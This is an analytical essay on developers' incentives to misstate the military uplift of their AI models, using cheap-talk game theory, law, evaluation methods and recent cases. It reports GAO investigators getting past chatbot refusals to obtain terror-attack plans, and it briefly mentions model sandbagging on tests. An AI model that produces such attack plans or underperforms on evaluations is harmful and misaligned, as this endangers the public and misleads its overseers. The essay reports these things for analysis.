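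Changes in valuation involve much larger sums than defense contracts. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. If a reputation for very powerful models raised that by 1 percent, shareholders would gain $15 billion, 150 times the yearly contract ceiling. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 percent, so they would gain about $1.5 billion. Nobody has shown that claims of military uplift raise a developer's valuation. Investors mostly seem interested in sales of Claude to businesses, and a claim that a model is useful in war might put some of them off.

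A high figure can also lead to restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply, and the department later lifted the restrictions. The company earned $11.6 billion that quarter, or about $127 million a day from all its products, so a complete one-day shutdown would cost more than the Pentagon agreement could bring in over a year. The actual daily loss was smaller because other models kept running. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls. A developer making that argument has a strong incentive to give a low figure.

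Some restrictions help the developer that asks for them. If a safety rule cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.06 percent of its October run rate on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend half of it. Such a rule is a regulatory moat, meaning that it burdens rivals more than the firm that argued for it. A developer hoping for one would do better to say that frontier models in general are dangerous than that its own model is. The June controls applied to two named models from one company, and competitors could still sell theirs.

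Developers' employees and the public also hear these claims, and many of them dislike weapons work. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the companies keep their public descriptions of permitted military uses vague so that their leaders retain "optionality". She recalls that Google called its image-recognition software for the Pentagon "non-offensive" in 2018, and she suggests that such language may be meant to soften criticism from staff and the public. Her evidence concerns what the companies allow, and she gives no estimates of uplift. Calling software "non-offensive" still makes its contribution to an attack sound small, even if it finds the target.

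### What an unverifiable claim can tell a buyer

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and the listener can't verify it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) introduced the theory to a general audience of economists. A developer's forecast about an unreleased model is close to pure cheap talk, while a benchmark score that the buyer can reproduce is not.

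Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the basic model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). When the model is applied to uplift, only the developer knows the true value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to believe the truth, while the developer wants the buyer to believe a value higher than the truth by a fixed amount *b*.

The developer can't credibly report an exact number, because it would add *b* and the buyer would subtract it, which would tempt the developer to add more. But it can credibly report a coarse grade. Suppose *b* is 0.1, and the developer says "low" when uplift is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The buyer takes "low" to mean 0.15 and "high" to mean 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer whose true value is exactly 0.3 would like the buyer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no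 preference between the two grades. Developers with values below 0.3 therefore prefer to say "low", and those with values above it prefer to say "high".

In general, *N* grades are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven grades, and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two. At 0.25 or more, the buyer learns nothing from what the developer says.

In this model, a buyer who understands the developer's motive is right on average, however much the developer wants to exaggerate. The bias still leaves the buyer with less detail, unable to distinguish an uplift of 0.4 from one of 0.9. But the buyer has to know the bias, *b*, including whether it is positive or negative. The Pentagon would have trouble working that out for a developer that wants both to win a contract and to avoid a restriction.

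### One statement to two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that adding a second listener can make the speaker more honest with the first. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A model's military uplift is either high or low, and only the developer knows which. If the Pentagon believes it is high, the developer gains 10 if the belief is correct and 5 if it is wrong. The gain is smaller in the second case because the model performs worse than the Pentagon expected and the developer loses later sales. If a regulator believes uplift is high, it imposes restrictions, and the developer loses *R*. If both believe uplift is low, the developer gains and loses nothing.

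If the developer makes one public statement and both audiences believe it, the developer gains 10 − *R* by saying "high" when that is true and 5 − *R* when it is false. It gains zero by saying "low", whether or not that is true.

| Cost of restrictions (*R*) | Value of saying "high" if true | Value of saying "high" if false | What the developer says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | −2 | −7 | Always "low" |
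| 7 | 3 | −2 | The truth |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | Always "high" |
| −2 | 12 | 7 | Always "high" |

The developer is honest when *R* is between 5 and 10. It is tempted to understate uplift when *R* is above 10 and to overstate it when *R* is below 5. The last row shows a regulatory moat, where the restrictions hurt rivals so much that the developer gains from them. *R* is then negative, and neither audience gives the developer a reason to admit that uplift is low.

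If *R* is 7 and the developer briefs each audience in private, it will tell the Pentagon "high" whatever the truth, because that answer is worth 10 or 5 to it. It will tell the regulator "low", because "high" would lose it 7 and "low" would lose it nothing. Listeners who understand these incentives will ignore both briefings. If both audiences instead believe what they are told, they will hold opposite beliefs about the same model, and one of them will be wrong. Farrell and Gibbons call the public case mutual discipline, because the speaker is credible when addressing both audiences together but would not be credible to either alone.

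The range of *R* in which the developer is honest is as wide as the gap between 10 and 5, so it depends on how much the developer later loses from a false claim. If the Pentagon rarely notices when a model underperforms, a false "high" might be worth 9, and the developer would be honest only for *R* between 9 and 10. If the Pentagon tested every model thoroughly, a false "high" might be worth nothing, and the range would run from 0 to 10. Thorough testing by the Pentagon would therefore make the developer's public statements more informative for the regulator too.

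A regulator usually doesn't know *R* for a particular developer. Suppose it thinks high and low uplift are equally likely, that *R* is equally likely to be 7 or 12, and that it should restrict the model only if high uplift is more likely than low. If the developer says "high", the regulator can be certain that uplift is high, because a developer says so only when it is true. If the developer says "low", the probability of high uplift falls only from one half to one third, because a developer with *R* at 12 says "low" whether or not it is true. When a developer fears restrictions, a high figure from it is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one.

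Private statements are sometimes more informative than public ones. Suppose the Pentagon's tests are so good that a false "high" gives the developer a net loss of 1. The developer would then tell the Pentagon the truth in private. If it had to speak publicly with *R* at 12, it would always say "low", and the Pentagon would learn less. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008), a master's thesis that extends the 1989 model to a speaker with three possible types, found cases where private talk informs the listeners and no public statement is credible. So secrecy between a developer and the Pentagon can have an honest purpose if the Pentagon checks what it hears.

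The theory's general mechanism has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory. Speakers conveyed more information in the games where honest communication is possible in theory, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first. But the value of *R* for Anthropic or OpenAI can't be measured in a laboratory game.

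The example also leaves out that the Pentagon and the Commerce Department belong to the same government and can compare what the developer tells them, which would restore some of the discipline that private briefings remove. But the Pentagon mostly cares about uplift to American forces, while a regulator mostly cares about uplift to enemies or terrorists. When the figures for these two kinds of uplift differ, even a public statement disciplines the developer less than the model predicts.

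### Legal penalties for a false figure

American law penalizes some false statements about uplift, including through lawsuits, but the penalties for understating it differ from those for overstating it.

The False Claims Act covers people who knowingly submit false claims for payment to the federal government, or make false statements that matter to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower who brings the case can keep part of the money. If the Pentagon had paid $2 million and received nothing of value, triple damages would be about $6 million. In practice, the Act is mostly a risk for developers who overstate, since a supplier that lies to get paid usually promises more than it can deliver. A forecast that knowingly understates risk could also qualify if the Pentagon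 paid for the forecast itself, as it does under the 2025 agreements, though proving that a prediction was knowingly false would be difficult.

Securities law matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading registration statement without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. They have a reason to sue if they paid too much, which could happen if the company exaggerated what its product can do or played down a danger. Investors rarely sue because a company's warnings were too pessimistic. A company therefore has the least legal risk under this law if it gives low estimates of the uplift its customers get and high estimates of the harm its models could do in the wrong hands.

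Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The warning is consistent with what Amodei has said for years, including his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. But a risk factor also protects the company in court and contains no estimate that could turn out wrong, so the warning is poor evidence either that Anthropic overstates the danger or that the danger is real.

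California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a law about uplift estimates. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

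SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. So a developer may break this law by misleading the public about how much its model would help a terrorist make a virus, but probably not by misleading the public about how much the model helps the US Air Force. The law also covers exaggeration, but an attorney general worried about public safety would be more likely to pursue a company that hid a danger.

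Private briefings to federal officials fall under an older criminal statute on false statements, which applies whether a lie understates or overstates uplift. Prosecutors have to prove that the speaker knowingly and willfully said something false that mattered. An optimistic choice of test or baseline would rarely meet that standard.

Most of these penalties are small compared with the billions that Anthropic said it could lose through exclusion. Investor lawsuits are the most likely exception, because damages can grow with the size of the share sale.

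### Bias that nobody intends

The two-audience model treats the developer as a single calculating speaker that knows the truth. A real developer employs thousands of people, many of whom are unsure how much its AI models add to military power and would object to publishing a false number. Incentives can still bias what the developer publishes.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach conclusions that one would like to be true. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people do this only as far as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable to them. Developers estimating uplift have plenty of room to construct one, because the evidence is thin and they can choose among baselines.

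An experiment on legal bargaining by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) shows how early the bias can begin. Pairs of people read the same material from a lawsuit and tried to agree on a settlement, one as plaintiff and the other as defendant. When they learned their roles only after reading, 6 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 percent when they knew their roles beforehand. Those who knew beforehand also disagreed much more about what a judge would award. Knowing their role seems to have changed how they read the evidence, and a developer's testers likewise know which side they are on before they see any results.

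Even careful checking can produce bias if people check some results more carefully than others. Suppose a model is exactly at a capability threshold, so that each run of a noisy test is equally likely to come out above or below it. One team expects the model to be safe. It accepts any result below the threshold, but repeats the test after a result above it, in case something went wrong, and reports the second result. This team reports "above" only when both runs are above the threshold, which happens a quarter of the time. A team that expects a breakthrough and repeats only the low results reports "above" three quarters of the time. Both teams could keep accurate records of every test they reported, so an auditor who saw only those records might not notice the bias.

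What a developer tests probably matters more than how it handles the results. Frontier safety frameworks mostly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so safety teams publish on those subjects. Military planning and intelligence analysis seldom appear. Sales staff cover them instead, with demonstrations of work that the model does well. A company could publish low figures for attackers and high figures for customers without anyone deciding to, because different departments tested different things. The difference grows if the safety team has less time for elicitation than the engineers who adapt the model to a customer's task.

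The people who run the tests may also own part of the company. The Paypers expected Anthropic's listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Their wealth depends on the share price, which defense revenue barely affects, so they have little personal reason to protect a Pentagon contract. They gain much more from the belief that the models are powerful and that the company can control them. Many employees probably believed this before they had any shares, since people who think AI will matter enormously are more likely to go and work on it. If that belief leads them to overestimate uplift, it would do so even without defense revenue.

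## Looking for understatement

A developer can understate military uplift without reporting a false number. It may never test the military task, or report only whether a model passed a very high threshold. It may put little effort into eliciting the model's full capabilities, or test the public model while selling a government variant. If a rival country's army starts using the model, the developer may call that use insignificant. Outsiders can look for signs of each of these practices, though most of the signs also have innocent explanations.

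### Weapons that the frameworks leave out

A company that never tests a capability publishes no estimate of it, so it has not strictly understated anything. But if the company announces that a model crossed none of its thresholds, readers may wrongly assume that the thresholds cover military work. An outsider can look for this gap by comparing the dangers listed in the company's framework with the tasks in its defense contracts.

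METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers as of December 2025. None of the policies lists conventional weapons, such as guns, explosives and missiles, among the dangers it covers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also have no threshold for them.

| Developer | Version | Dangers covered | Conventional weapons threshold |
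| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | None, though it mentions weapons development |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | None |
| Google DeepMind | As of December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | None listed |
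| Meta | As of December 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | None listed |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | Malicious use, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control | None listed |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is old but still in use. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework to classify its newest model on 1 September.

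OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is evidence against a general habit of understatement. Cybersecurity matters a great deal to military customers because armed forces attack computer networks too, and the framework lists the hacking of military systems among the dangers at this level. OpenAI reported the high capability even though doing so burdened it with a requirement for stronger safeguards.

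Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering conventional weapons. One of its thresholds is for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields, such as "weapons development", where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. But Anthropic says that for now it will test for this ability only in AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A model could therefore be excellent at designing missiles without meeting the threshold.

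Anthropic's reasons for focusing on AI research are that it is easier to assess than other fields, and that faster AI research would soon speed up the others. Both reasons are plausible. Still, someone who read only that a model had not crossed the threshold for "automated R&D in key domains" might think Anthropic had checked the model's skill at weapons design.

In September 2026, Breaking Defense published *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Brobst argued that AI companies hire specialists, write risk reports and fund outside groups to deal with weapons of mass destruction, but do much less about conventional weapons such as guns and bombs, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people a year. The militant group ISIS has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters, and its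 operatives have asked AI for help with homemade bombs. Police described the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

Brobst thinks AI could make such attacks deadlier because many fail through technical incompetence and poor logistics. In one of his scenarios, militants in Africa capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, use AI to translate its manual, and then use the gun to capture more weapons. He wants the companies to hire experts in conventional weapons and tighten their safeguards on translating such manuals.

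His examples show that terrorists use AI but not how much it adds. Ordinary translation software might translate the machine gun manual nearly as well. He uses the Oklahoma City bombers to show what better information can do, but they got theirs from military training, printed manuals and a novel. He also writes about terrorists rather than armies, and he doesn't blame defense revenue. He thinks the neglect is against the companies' own interests, since a major attack could bring the heavy regulation they want to avoid.

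### A bar set at thousands of deaths

Some thresholds are so high that a large uplift can fall below them. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

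Brobst compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. A model that helped a group carry out the larger attack instead of the smaller would have increased the deaths about ninefold, but the toll would still be far below the threshold in OpenAI's definition. If AI added 40 deaths to each of 30 attacks in a year, 1,200 more people would die, though no single attack would come near that threshold.

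Military uplift fits these definitions even less well. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A staff that picks targets twice as fast may affect thousands of lives, but over the course of a war.

The sign of a high threshold is that a developer reports uplift as "below the threshold" without giving a number. That description fits both no uplift and a ninefold increase, so readers need the underlying result.

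The choice of baseline can also hide uplift. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Other companies compare their models with what is available now, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Microsoft's baseline includes current models that anyone can download, and Meta's includes other frontier models.

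The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep". If ten models in a row each add 8 percent to what an attacker could do with the one before, the last one more than doubles the attacker's original ability (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16). Yet every developer could truthfully report a small increase. Readers can detect this if the developer publishes the date of its baseline.

The baseline came into dispute in November 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as attackers and got past each model's refusals. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), two models suggested a vehicle bomb and the other two suggested a drone attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. Experts told the GAO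 that the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

Anthropic questioned whether the GAO's tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). A company that fears restrictions has a reason to raise this objection, and Anthropic had recently been through an export ban. But the objection is correct. The GAO had no group planning the same attacks with only a search engine, so its tests recorded what the models supplied but couldn't measure how much that added to what a search engine provides.

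OpenAI responded differently. It replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported that the newer model generally refused more of them. IBTimes UK noted that nobody had independently verified this result in the GAO's report. More refusals reduce the help that a terrorist gets from the public product, but they are weak evidence of what the same model could do for a customer whose version rarely refuses.

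### How little the omission proves

Developers have reasons unrelated to defense revenue for leaving conventional weapons out of their frameworks. The Forum describes the frameworks as extra scrutiny for the most severe risks, on top of a company's other policies. Those policies cover some conventional weapons. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

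Another reason is that states already have large arsenals. The Forum says developers concentrate on AI that could give poorly resourced groups abilities that only a few well-resourced ones have had. An air force can already obtain missiles without AI. This is a better reason for leaving out the weapons than for leaving out military planning. To decide whether a danger is new, OpenAI considers whether someone could already achieve the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If 20 people with AI really could replace a targeting cell of 2,000, the outcome would be new by this test because it would cost less.

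Secrecy is another obstacle, because a company can't easily grade a model's answers when the correct ones are secret. Some work on conventional weapons would raise this problem, as nuclear and radiological weapons do. OpenAI puts those two in a separate category for research, and says its response to them would involve the US government because classified information is difficult to handle. But secrecy doesn't explain why the frameworks leave out planning, since MA-Bench tested mission analysis with fictional crises and no classified material.

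Developers may also not count help for American forces as a danger, since providing that help is the product's purpose.

The timing doesn't fit a revenue explanation either. OpenAI's first framework, published in late 2023, had no category for conventional weapons. The company still prohibited all military use of its models at the time, and according to Shoker the ban ended only in 2024. Developers without large Pentagon agreements have also left out conventional weapons. METR's 12 include Magic, an American coding startup, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, and neither is among the Pentagon's suppliers in the agreements of 2025 and 2026. These cases aren't fully independent, because companies borrow from one another. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

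An observation that is almost as likely without a bias as with one is weak evidence of the bias. Suppose a developer influenced by defense revenue would certainly leave conventional weapons out, and one without that influence would do so 95 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then put the chance of influence at about 51 percent after seeing the omission. Revenue might still help explain why nobody has added them since. Better evidence would be a company that dropped a planned threshold after winning a contract, or internal messages in which managers rejected one for commercial reasons.

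### Weak elicitation

A developer can test the right task and still get a low score by making little effort to draw out the model's ability. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. One was best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. The other was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering.

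The effect can be large. Suppose the officer who needs four hours to write a plan by hand and half an hour to check one has an aid that gets a plan right only 20 percent of the time. If she tries it once and writes the plan herself when it fails, her average time is 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7 hours, a saving of 18 minutes. If she lets it try up to ten times and stops at the first good plan, it succeeds 89 percent of the time, and her average falls to about 2 hours and 40 minutes, a saving of 80 minutes with the same model. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary fact will probably fail in the same way all ten times.

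Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it was now tracking such gaps. It made this admission voluntarily, nine months before its Pentagon agreement, so the admission is poor evidence of a bias from defense revenue. Time pressure is a more likely cause of such gaps. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones, and it extended the interval to six months.

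Outsiders can sometimes detect weak elicitation by running the same test on the same model with more effort. If their score is far higher, the developer's was too low. They can also read the developer's description of its method, if there is one. METR found commitments to full elicitation in seven of the 12 policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none in xAI's.

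An honest test of how much a model helps one actor can also underestimate how much it would help another. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, required elicitation that matched the efforts the company expected from potential adversaries. Imitating a small group of terrorists takes much less effort than a defense contractor would put into adapting the model for an army, so the resulting estimate might be far too low for the army even if it is accurate for the terrorists.

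Sometimes the model itself causes the understatement. OpenAI is studying "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. To correct for this, OpenAI proposes better elicitation or a deliberately high estimate of the model's abilities.

### The public model and the government variant

If a public model refuses 60 of 100 military planning requests and gives a useful answer to three quarters of the rest, it gives 30 useful answers. A government variant with the same skill that refuses only two requests would give about 73. Someone who tested the public model and counted its refusals as failures would underestimate the variant's usefulness by more than half.

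Developers can avoid this error by testing versions of their models that don't refuse requests. OpenAI's framework refers to evaluations of its models "without safeguards in place", and results from such tests may apply to a government variant with the same underlying abilities. Those results would not account for extra training on military material, or for tasks that the developer never tested. Reviewers can look for this error by checking whether the version named in the safety report differs from the one named in the contract.

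Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly require a published risk assessment for a government variant. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its "publicly deployed" models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. A model available only to government customers may belong to neither group. The policy requires a senior official to review major contracts for consistency with it, but that review need not be public. If Anthropic did include a government variant in a Risk Report, it could redact the details for national security or contractual reasons, but it would have to disclose that it had done so.

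Neither Anthropic's policy nor the contract passages quoted by The Intercept mention a published assessment of any government variant. A classified assessment may exist, and for some military work only a classified one would make sense. In that case, the public could not tell whether a careful assessment had been done or none had.

The dispute over OpenAI's "Mission Models" shows how hard it is to establish even what the government asked for. The Intercept's lawsuit produced a version of the contract, labeled P00003, that expanded the 2025 agreement. It listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables, and defined these as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same label.

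The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft. When its reporters asked whether the document was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Within days the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

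OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, promised The Intercept a full explanation of how the wrong document could have been released and confirmed, then stopped responding. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the final text. The Intercept has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it is suing over copyright, but the government's reversal doesn't depend on The Intercept's interpretation.

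OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because contracts go through drafts and government offices sometimes release the wrong files. The signed version could settle the matter, and both parties presumably have it. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses.

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. That would make the variant more useful to a soldier than the public model, but it would not show whether OpenAI underestimated the difference. The clause contains no estimate of uplift, and nobody has shown that OpenAI published a low estimate and also applied it to such a variant.

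### When a rival's army uses the model

In 2024, Meta had to respond to a report of foreign military use of its model, when it had no Pentagon agreement like those of 2025 to protect. On 1 November, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from a leading People's Liberation Army research academy, had used an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a military tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The researchers had adapted the model with only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and Reuters could not confirm how well the tool worked.

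Meta replied that its terms prohibited such use and that a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing enormous sums in AI. Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

The two statements are compatible, because the Chinese researchers had used an old, small model, while Meta was offering Americans newer ones for different work. But Meta didn't estimate how much ChatBIT added to Chinese military work, and China's spending on AI doesn't measure that. A quick dismissal without a measurement is the sign of understatement to look for. Meta's dismissal may well have been right, since Chinese companies had capable models of their own by then, and an army that could use those would have gained little from an old version of Llama.

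Defense revenue is an unlikely motive here because Meta let people download Llama for free. Meta had a larger stake in open release, which means publishing a model so that anyone can download and modify it. Some American politicians already wanted to restrict this, and evidence that Llama had helped the Chinese military would have strengthened their case. In the two-audience model, Meta had a lot to lose from restrictions and little to gain from defense sales, so it would have had a reason to play down the Chinese use even if the Pentagon had never been a customer.

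## Looking for overstatement

A developer can also publish an estimate that is too high without using a false number. Suppose ten kinds of staff task take up a quarter of officers' week, and a model cuts the time spent on them by 20 percent on average, including the time needed to check its output. The developer demonstrates only the three tasks on which the model did best, where the saving is 40 percent. It leaves out the checking time, which raises the saving to 70 percent. It then announces that the model makes "military planning" 70 percent faster, although the model saves officers only 5 percent of their week (0.25 × 0.2).

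An outsider can correct for these steps by asking for the results on the other seven tasks, the checking time, and the share of the week the tasks take up. In this respect overstatement is easier to catch than understatement, because the developer has made a claim that others can try to reproduce.

### Demonstrations and missing error rates

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10), so a company can usually film a success by trying repeatedly. A demonstration is therefore weak evidence if the company doesn't report the number of attempts. Repeated attempts are fair if the user could repeat them too, as a hacker can by trying an attack many times on a copy of the target's software. They are less fair when the user is a pilot who may get only one chance.

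A success rate can also depend on a few easy cases. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published tests of the model's hacking ability. In one test, the model attacked a version of the Firefox browser with some defenses removed and fully succeeded 72 percent of the time. Nearly all of the successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. Without those two flaws, the rate was 4.4 percent. Anthropic reported both figures, but someone who saw only the first would greatly overestimate the model's ability to attack an up-to-date browser.

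Counts of successes can mislead in another way if the developer leaves out the errors. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws in a program and engineers need two hours to check each report. If 900 of the flaws are real, the engineers spend about 2.2 hours per real flaw. If only 100 are real, they spend 20 hours per real flaw. The developer could announce "1,000 flaws" in either case. In targeting, a false positive is much more serious than wasted engineering time, because it could lead to an attack on the wrong people.

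People other than AI developers sometimes exaggerate too. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) called frightening accounts of AI perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example was the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told an audience at Davos in January that recent years had shown AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". A listener can try to trace such a claim to the experiment behind it and check whether the retelling made it stronger.

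### Arms races and dangerous secrets

A forecast of an arms race can make a model seem valuable to an army even if no one has tested the model. A general who believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI may feel obliged to buy the model even if it did badly in last month's trial. Such a forecast deserves little weight when it includes no date and no result that would prove it wrong.

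Outsiders can measure part of the race. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the leading closed models. On cyber tasks, the Chinese models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for open models had been six to ten months. So a developer who warned in 2026 that Chinese models were catching up at hacking had some evidence, but not about how well the Chinese military uses the models.

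A developer can also cite danger as the reason for keeping a model secret or selling it only to chosen customers. The restriction makes the claim harder to check and makes the model seem very powerful. Customers who get access may feel that they have something their competitors lack. To judge whether the danger is real, outsiders can check whether the company gave independent testers access and whether rivals already sell something similar without obvious harm.

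When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, critics hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios also gave a good innocent explanation for the warnings. Developers work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later models months in advance. A sincere and accurate warning can therefore look just like an advertisement until outsiders can use the model.

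### The case against general benchmarks

A true test score becomes an overstatement if the developer offers it as proof of something the test didn't measure. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that this is happening with military AI.

They start from how engineers decide whether something like a nuclear plant is safe enough. Society first decides, through elected representatives and regulators, how much risk it will tolerate. Above that level, called the risk threshold, someone has to act. Engineers then test whether the system stays below the threshold in the conditions where people will use it. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

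Khlaaf and Myers West complain that frontier safety frameworks contain nothing comparable. For example, developers promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but don't say what probability of one would be acceptable. OpenAI's framework does define severe harm numerically, but only by its size, not its acceptable probability.

For comparison, they reproduce the safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade protective systems. The lowest of the four levels allows a system to fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases where someone needs it, and the highest allows no more than 0.01 percent. If these levels are applied loosely to the earlier examples, a planning aid that is right 95 percent of the time would reach only the lowest. The 99.9 percent accuracy needed to expect a single error in 1,000 engagements would just reach the third.

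Khlaaf and Myers West base their objection to benchmarks on an analogy with aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on puzzles or other generic tasks can't establish that it will do well at command and control or at finding targets. Khlaaf and Myers West call these scores a "manufactured metric" that companies use to present broad ability as military advantage. They think military users should rely on tests of the specific application, followed by war games and live exercises, because war keeps producing situations that are new to the model. Readers can spot this kind of overstatement by checking whether the test behind a military claim included any military task.

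Much of their evidence consists of engineering standards that the developers' methods don't meet, but they also cite military practice:

- The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate these models. It tested general capabilities instead of applying traditional safety procedures, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".
- The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, warned of "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and did not recommend them for operational use.
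- In Gaza, Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations when choosing targets, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. Another Israeli algorithm estimated how many civilians were near a target from cell tower data, so it missed people whose phones were off and children who had none.

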